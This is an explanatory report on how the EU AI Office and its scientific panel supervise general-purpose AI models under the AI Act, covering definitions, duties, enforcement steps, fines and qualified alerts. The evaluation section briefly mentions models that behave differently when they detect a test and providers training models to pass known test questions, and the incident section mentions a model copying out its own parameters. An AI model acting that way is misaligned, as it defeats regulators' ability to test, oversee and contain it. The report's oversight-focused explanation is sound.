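# The EU AI Office and its scientific panel: who supervises advanced AI models in Europe, and how independently

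## The rules for advanced AI models and the bodies that enforce them

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, as does the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the Office as the only authority with the power to supervise providers of these models across the EU.

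The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations (Nathalie Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*). Most of the Act's rules classify AI by what people use it for. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as border control and law enforcement. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Everything else may go on the market without any special requirement. When the European Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this last group, according to its FAQ on the Act. General-purpose models have no single use by which to rank them, and the Act covers them in a separate chapter.

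### Models, systems and systemic risk

An AI model is a component that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, that let people or other software use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a chat window and tools. AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, have no legal category of their own. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to it. The distinction matters because the AI Office oversees the models, while national authorities oversee most of the systems.

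The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is loose. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Companies cannot easily check a model against this wording, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that set a compute threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so a narrow model above it may fall outside the definition and a versatile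 model below it may still qualify.

The definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. But the European Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, at least where the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or its use affects people's rights there.

A smaller group of GPAI models carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products that rely on them. *Article 51* of the Act sets out two ways a model can enter this group. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times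 the threshold for an ordinary GPAI model. The second is designation by the Commission, which may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning from the scientific panel. Designation allows the Commission to include dangerous models that took less compute to train, and it can consider a model's autonomy or access to tools when deciding.

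A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will. It may try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. Evidence of safeguards will generally not be enough, because safeguards mitigate a systemic risk without changing the fact that the model presents one. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's case.

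Compute is a crude proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under a power the law gives it and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission has put the 10^25 figure under review, according to its undated overview for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

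Developers release new versions of their models every few months, often under new names. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, as a single model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission accepts that a version released now may also qualify for that grace period if it derives from an older run. A different company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

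### What providers must do

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 adds four heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it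 misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. Serious incidents include deaths, grave disruption of critical infrastructure and, on the Commission's interpretation, cases in which a model's parameters are stolen or copied out by the model itself.

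Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough and what a sound risk assessment looks like. The Code of Practice fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups, and it was published on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code are binding. Signatories can show that they meet the law by following the Code, which the Commission and the member states have confirmed as adequate. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, and the Commission judges whether those are adequate. The Code is meant to serve until European standards bodies publish technical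 standards. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The Commission and the origins of the AI Office

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes most EU laws, manages the EU's budget and, in some fields, especially competition law, investigates and fines companies. A college of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, leads the Commission under a president elected by the European Parliament. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Below the college, career officials and contract staff work in departments, most of them called directorates-general. A department has no legal existence apart from the Commission. It works under a commissioner, shares the Commission's budget and hierarchy, and acts in the Commission's name.

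An EU agency is a separate legal person created by an EU law, with its own director, management board and budget. Examples are the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Agency for Fundamental Rights. Many agencies only advise or gather information, so being separate does not by itself make an agency powerful. A national regulator is an authority of one member state and is not part of the EU institutions. Its powers apply in that state's territory, even when it enforces EU rules.

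The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) is dated 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the AI Act. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the decision, and it took effect on 21 February, before the Act became law. It placed the Office in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office's officials were to come from existing DG CONNECT staff, and its operating money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme for digital technology.

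The decision made the Office responsible for both supervising the AI industry and helping it grow. Its supervisory tasks are to develop ways to test GPAI models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions. It also has to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to European competitiveness.

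The AI Act left this arrangement in place. It defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the supervision of AI, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The article on the Office, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 64*, has two sentences. They task the Commission with developing expertise through the Office and require member states to facilitate the Office's work, but they do not mention its independence. By contrast, the European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

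### From duties to enforcement

The duties of GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the next twelve months. During that time, the AI Office collected notifications and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission had promised to presume that signatories who could not yet follow the whole Code were acting in good faith.

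The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The duties on providers had already applied for ten months. Two months later, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office presented the change as modest, saying that dialogue was still its "first tool of choice" and that it would keep the new powers for cases that talks do not settle.

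The AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit, which now covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office therefore supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority generally supervises one that another firm builds on the same model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, covers AI systems that EU institutions use.

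### The bodies around the AI Office

The scientific panel concentrates on GPAI models and systemic risk. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day, has a much broader remit and a much looser connection to model supervision. It advises the Commission and the AI Board on anything in the Act, including technical standards and the practical difficulties of applying the law. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, for two-year terms, renewable once. The Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), ENISA and the three European standards organisations hold permanent seats alongside them. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to FRA (2026).

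The Act requires the Advisory Forum's membership to be balanced, so that no one group dominates the advice. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy organisation, objects in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. How much this matters depends partly on the voting rules, which were still open when ECNL wrote, and on how often the Commission or the Board requests the Forum's opinion. The Forum gives opinions at their request, and neither has to follow them.

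The AI Office provides the secretariat for the AI Board and administrative support for the panel and the Forum, so all three rely on the Office, which they advise, to organise their meetings.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints them | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials and contract staff in DG CONNECT | The Commission | Investigates and prepares decisions on GPAI models and some AI systems; the decisions are legally the Commission's |
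| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission | Advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities; can issue qualified alerts |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Each member state | Advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, plus five permanent members | The Commission selects the 174; the AI Act names the permanent members | Advises the Commission and the AI Board |
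| National authorities | Staff of national regulators | Each member state designates its own authorities | Decide on most AI systems in their own country; no power to enforce the GPAI model rules |

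## The AI Office's powers, from a question to a fine

The AI Act lists the European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models in order of severity, from requests for information to fines, but the Commission does not have to use the milder ones first. For example, it can fine a provider for missing paperwork without testing the model, and it can test a model that may pose a systemic risk without first sending a written request.

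### Who decides and who does the work

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on GPAI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. It also preserves the Commission's freedom to organise itself (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*), so the Commission can choose which officials handle a case and who approves the result. National regulators may ask the Commission to act when they need its help.

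The articles that follow generally use "AI Office" for monitoring, testing and talking to providers, and "Commission" for any step that obliges a provider to do something. The legal difference is small, because a reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff prepare a case and the Commission takes the binding decisions.

None of these articles specifies who signs, which depends on the Commission's internal rules. The 27 commissioners can decide together, empower one commissioner to decide for all of them, or delegate routine measures to a director-general. The commissioners adopt fines together in competition cases, and they would probably do the same for a fine on a model provider. A request for information is more routine, and a senior official could sign it under a delegation.

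| Step | Whom the Act names | Whom they must consult | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | AI Office | Nobody | No specific penalty; a formal request can follow |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | Nobody | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office evaluates; Commission requests access and appoints outside experts | AI Board | Fine |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Commission | Nobody, but the provider has a right to be heard | Fine |
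| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | Commission | Nobody | Commission can reopen the case |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | Nobody, but the provider has a right to be heard | Commission can enforce payment |

The Act left much of the procedure to implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on them. Article 92(6) required one on evaluations, and Article 101(6) required one on fines. The Commission covered both in one regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It had opened a draft for public comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The committee gave a favourable opinion, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the regulation on 20 July. The regulation entered into force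 on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That was eight days after the enforcement powers began.

### Monitoring, dialogue and complaints

The AI Office may monitor any provider of a GPAI model without first receiving a complaint or suspecting a breach, and this includes checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. The Commission has indicated that for signatories it will focus on adherence to the Code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their approach in more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

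Most monitoring happens in the technical compliance dialogues the Office has held with providers since 2025. These are informal, and Article 101 has no fine specifically for declining to take part. A provider that refused all contact might still breach its general duty under Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, considers it "highly plausible" that the Commission can fine a breach of that duty. The Office would have little reason to test this, since it could send a formal request instead, and ignoring one is clearly an offence.

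The AI Office may open a structured dialogue, a more formal kind of conversation with the provider, before the Commission requests information, requests access to a model or orders a corrective measure. Before an access request, the Office uses the dialogue to learn how the provider tests the model internally and what safeguards it has. The Office never has to hold a dialogue, but inviting a provider to one restarts the time limit for imposing a fine. A dialogue before a corrective measure lets the provider of a systemic-risk model offer binding commitments.

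Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a right to complain about that model's provider. They are well placed to notice problems because the provider must give them technical information and they see how the model behaves in a product. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must identify the provider's point of contact, set out the facts and the rules at issue, and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds a signed form, which companies can submit in any official EU language with any supporting evidence they have.

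The Commission promises to keep these complaints confidential, but it does not accept anonymous ones. That could deter a small firm from complaining about a model its product depends on. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

A complaint does not oblige the Office to open a case, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply. But when national regulators ask the Office to look into an AI system that the Office supervises, it must tell them within four months whether it will act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before it closes them without a fine.

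No one else has a direct right to complain to the Commission about a model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from individuals and organisations, but only about AI systems, and it excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books without respecting copyright therefore cannot use either channel. The Future of Life Institute suggests complaining to a national regulator, which must take individual complaints into account and could then ask the Commission to act. This relies on a broad reading of the Act's complaints article, and the institute acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed that reading.

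### Requests for information

Formal enforcement usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission ask for the documentation that providers have to keep, or any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement or consult the AI Board first. It may also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work.

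Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission chooses the deadline but must consider the circumstances and the provider's right to be heard. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. It may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they send.

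The Act requires the Commission and other authorities to request only strictly necessary data, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, secure the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties matter to developers of advanced models because the documents they submit may describe unpublished training methods or weaknesses in their safeguards.

EU enforcement law commonly distinguishes between a simple request for information and a request by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. A request by decision is legally binding, so the company has to answer in full, though it can challenge the decision in court. Competition authorities in Brussels have long used both, typically turning to a decision when a company does not cooperate.

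The AI Omnibus introduced this distinction for the AI systems that the Office supervises. If the provider of such a system does not comply with a request by decision, the Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which add up until the provider complies (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75c*).

The Act does not make this distinction for models. Article 91 obliges providers to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any kind of request. This has already caused some confusion. The AI Office titled its first requests to model providers, sent in August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyer used to competition cases would take this to mean a reply is voluntary, but a legal commentary on Mondaq describes requests to model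 providers as legally binding and warns of fines of up to 3% of turnover for ignoring them.

The wording of the Act supports the commentary. Still, a provider fined for ignoring a "simple" request could argue in court that the title had misled it. The Commission could avoid that argument by repeating the request as a formal decision before imposing a fine.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 mentions such payments in a sentence on how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation includes them in its time limits. But the sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to punish mentions only fines. The Commission would struggle to justify a daily penalty by citing a passing reference, especially since the Omnibus explicitly grants this power for AI systems. Without this power, the Commission could fine a provider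 that withholds documents but could not add a penalty for each day of delay.

### Evaluating a model

An evaluation lets the Office test a model itself instead of relying on what the provider reports. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on two grounds. The Office can evaluate any GPAI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information from earlier requests is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models with systemic risk, and it does not have to request documents first. A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation but is not required.

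The Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation. This is the only step between a first question and a fine that requires it to consult the member states. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, but the Act makes no exception to this requirement for urgent cases.

The Commission then requests access to the model. The Act mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside software can send a model prompts and receive its answers, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation goes much further. A request for access may cover:

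- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds;
- the infrastructure on which the provider runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

These levels of access allow different tests. Through an API, an evaluator can see how the model responds to a prompt, but the provider's filters may block some answers. With the weights, the evaluator can run a separate copy, retrain it to remove its safeguards and test what it can do without them. The evaluator can also study the model's internal workings for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test.

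The Commission must request access by formal decision, which specifies the tools, components and time limit. The decision may also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass them.

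Providers may well contest how far these rules go. An implementing act can fill in a law's details but cannot add to the powers it grants, and Article 92 does not mention model weights. The Commission can reply that weights fall under "further appropriate technical means and tools", a phrase broad enough to include them. The Act does name source code, which is also among a company's most sensitive assets. The Commission therefore seems to have the better argument, although only the EU courts can settle the question.

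The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, recruit other experts through an open call or hire them through public procurement. When checking their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, any earlier appointments as an evaluator, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out, which gives the Commission some flexibility in a field where many specialists have worked with the large developers.

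Each expert must declare their interests and keep appropriate security protocols throughout the appointment. A provider may object to the choice of expert, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Even then, the Commission may keep the expert.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but it cannot search the provider's offices for evidence about a model, because the articles on models do not include a power of inspection. Officials may carry out on-site inspections concerning the AI systems that the Office supervises, with a national judge's approval if necessary. If one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, an inspection concerning the chatbot might turn up material about the model. It is an open question whether the Commission could use that material in a case about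 the model.

### Corrective measures and withdrawal

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may require a provider to change its conduct or its model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation, copyright and representation duties. It can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

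Providers must comply, although the article uses the word "request". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure, and the Future of Life Institute bases the duty to comply on the general obligation to cooperate with the Commission.

The list omits Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider fails to protect such a model against theft, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55. But to order better security as a mitigation measure, the Commission must first evaluate the model and establish a serious concern. The evaluation takes time and requires consultation with the Board, so the Commission can more easily order a provider to adopt a missing copyright policy than to improve protection for a dangerous model.

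The power to restrict or withdraw a model might close this gap, since the Act does not tie that power to an evaluation or to particular duties. But restricting a model is much more drastic than ordering a repair, and the Commission would have to show that no milder measure would work. In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from people who already have it. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, the two have much the same effect, because the provider can cut off access. If the provider has published the weights, it can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve the copies others have made.

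The Commission can order the withdrawal of a model without first consulting the Board or warning national regulators. But the AI Office must notify the regulator responsible for a national market when it plans to take an AI system off that market.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may order urgent action if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. Interim measures are the Commission's fastest strong power over a model because they require only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and not a completed evaluation.

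The power to order interim measures may also be the most vulnerable in court. Article 93 does not mention such measures, and the two articles on which the implementing regulation is based concern evaluations and procedures for fines. The Commission could argue that an interim order is an urgent use of its existing power to restrict a model, and a provider could respond that the Commission has given itself a new power. This dispute would matter most in an emergency, when the Commission would have little time to resolve it.

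### Binding commitments

A provider can sometimes settle a case by offering commitments. If the AI Office opens a structured dialogue before a corrective measure, the provider may propose its own steps to reduce the risk, such as running additional tests before each release or limiting access to a dangerous capability. The Commission can then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Only providers of models with systemic risk can offer commitments, and only to address a systemic risk.

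Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law. For the Commission, commitments are quicker than litigation and can include technical details that it would struggle to write itself. Providers avoid an infringement decision. But a settled case produces no ruling on what the law requires, so other providers learn less from it. Christoph also warns that if the Office accepts vague assurances, providers will conclude that it is reluctant to confront them.

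The AI Act has fewer safeguards against weak commitments than competition law, which requires the Commission to publish a summary of proposed commitments and invite comments from others before accepting them. Article 93 of the AI Act has no such requirement, so downstream companies and outside researchers may not have a chance to point out that a commitment is too vague to check.

The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The last ground is useful because new tools or new ways of using a model can make it more dangerous long after the Commission has closed the case. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to treat it as a failure to comply with a measure or fine the provider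 for the underlying breach.

### The provider's rights and the road to a fine

Providers have procedural rights from the start. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the AI Act takes these rights, with the necessary changes, from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Under that article, an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company about it without delay and explain how to challenge it. The company normally has at least ten working days to give its views before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

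Fines follow a stricter procedure. The Commission may open formal proceedings at any point, and can use its other powers before doing so. Once proceedings are open, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, a written account of what it believes the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. CMS describes these defence rights as "tightly structured". Fifty pages is not a lot for a dispute over how a company tested a complex model, so much of the technical argument will probably end up in the annexes.

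The provider also has a right to see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with trade secrets blacked out. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the documents without redactions, provided they do not show them to the provider. These restrictions protect other firms whose secrets are in the file, such as a downstream provider that has complained. The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or the AI Board, although the Commission may use information from them if necessary to prove an infringement.

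The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine or close the case. It normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement was continuous, from the day it ended. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent before the EU courts does not count. Once a decision on a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce payment. It can extend this period by taking steps to collect the money.

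The Commission must inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate". When the AI Office makes a decision on fines for an AI system, it must publish the decision, including the parties' names and any penalty. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains a similar duty for models. The Commission may still choose to publish those decisions, as it usually does in competition cases.

### How high a fine can go

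The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a provider: breaching the rules on GPAI models, ignoring a request for information or answering it incorrectly, failing to carry out a corrective measure, and denying access for an evaluation. In each case, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it cannot fine a provider for an honest mistake that a careful company could also have made.

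The maximum fine on all four grounds is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Highest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
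| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

In theory, small companies face the highest maximum fines relative to their size. For AI systems, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule for models. The Commission's fines must still be proportionate. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those under a code of practice. A fine of three quarters of a start-up's annual revenue would be hard to defend except in an extreme case.

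The most important question for a provider that belongs to a larger group may be whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention the parent company's. Under competition law, the turnover of the whole economic unit counts, and Christoph takes the same approach when he calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. If only the turnover of the subsidiary that provides the model counted, the maximum fine could be far lower.

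Some commentary gives the wrong maximum fines for model providers. Christoph puts the maximum for ignoring an information request or denying access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. INNOQ's *Penalties for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* mentions 7% or €30 million for withholding information, and attributes its rules to Article 100, which covers fines on the EU's own institutions. Article 101 contains neither the 1% nor the 7% figure.

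Both percentages appear in Article 99, which covers AI systems. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the maximum fines under that article as 7% of turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act bans, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. A company that provides both a model and a chatbot can fall under both articles. With a turnover of €10 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million for misleading the Commission about its model and up to €100 million for misleading the AI Office about its chatbot. If the chatbot involved a banned practice, the maximum would be €700 million.

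The maximum fine for model developers, 3% of turnover, is lower than the maximums in two other major EU digital laws. Christoph notes that fines can reach 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation. But a developer that earns a large share of its revenue in the EU may worry more about losing access to that market than about a fine.

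### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts ordinarily review whether a Commission decision is lawful and annul it if it is not. For fines, Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can also replace the Commission's assessment with their own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that challenges a fine therefore risks, at least in principle, a higher one.

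Providers can also contest other binding decisions, such as an order to give access to a model. Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so the provider has to ask the court for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. This is difficult to show for a fine, because the Commission can pay the money back, but the provider has a stronger case over model weights or source code, because a later judgment cannot undo what the evaluators have already seen. The court's decision on suspension could therefore settle a dispute over access in practice within the first few weeks, well before the judges rule on whether the Commission was entitled to it.

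## The scientific panel and its right to raise an alert

Only the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that can prompt an investigation of a model. The Office can close an alert without acting on it, so the panel cannot force the Commission to act. The panel's influence comes from its members' expertise and from how awkward it would be for the Office to ignore a majority of the experts the Commission chose.

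### Tasks and working rules

According to *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, panel members help the AI Office develop tests and benchmarks for models, and advise it on whether a model counts as general-purpose or carries systemic risk. They can also help national market surveillance authorities. An authority applies to the AI Office for this help, and the Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office also considers how much time the experts have and whether all member states can access them.

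Most of the panel's working rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel regulation. It caps the panel at 60 members, and the Commission chose the maximum for the first term after consulting the AI Board. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair from its members, and the Commission appoints them. Each can serve at most two terms. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat.

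Experts could apply from 16 June to 14 September 2025. They needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence and measuring training compute. Suitable candidates who were not appointed went onto a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members during the term.

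Membership is unpaid, apart from travel and some other expenses. The Commission pays experts only for work the AI Office requested, when they serve as rapporteur (the member who leads the work) or contributor. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently earn nothing for it. Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules.

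The panel regulation counts majorities among all members, not only those who vote, so a majority of a full panel is 31.

| Decision | Support needed among 60 members | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with outside groups | 3 members ask the chair | Chair and secretariat |
| Request documents from a provider | 20 | AI Office and Commission |
| Recommend a chair and vice-chair | 31 | Commission |
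| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | Secretariat |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | Nobody |

The rules of procedure must cover voting, including voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. It is unclear whether the panel could approve an alert this way. The secretariat must publish the rules, but the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention any.

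### A qualified alert, step by step

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. Three panel members test it through its public interface and find that it can discover and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software about as well as the most advanced models can.

The panel regulation lets members of the scientific panel start drafting an alert on their own initiative at any time, without permission from the AI Office. It sets no minimum number of members needed to propose one, although the panel may add more specific procedures of its own.

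The three experts need one of the two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. On the first ground, the experts would describe a specific danger, such as attacks on hospitals in several countries. On the second, they would argue that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, without having to predict a particular harm. Both grounds require only a reasoned suspicion, so the panel does not have to prove its case before the Office investigates.

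An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The company in the example would then have to meet the heavier duties of Article 55.

The written alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information that members gathered themselves, such as the results of the hospital software tests.

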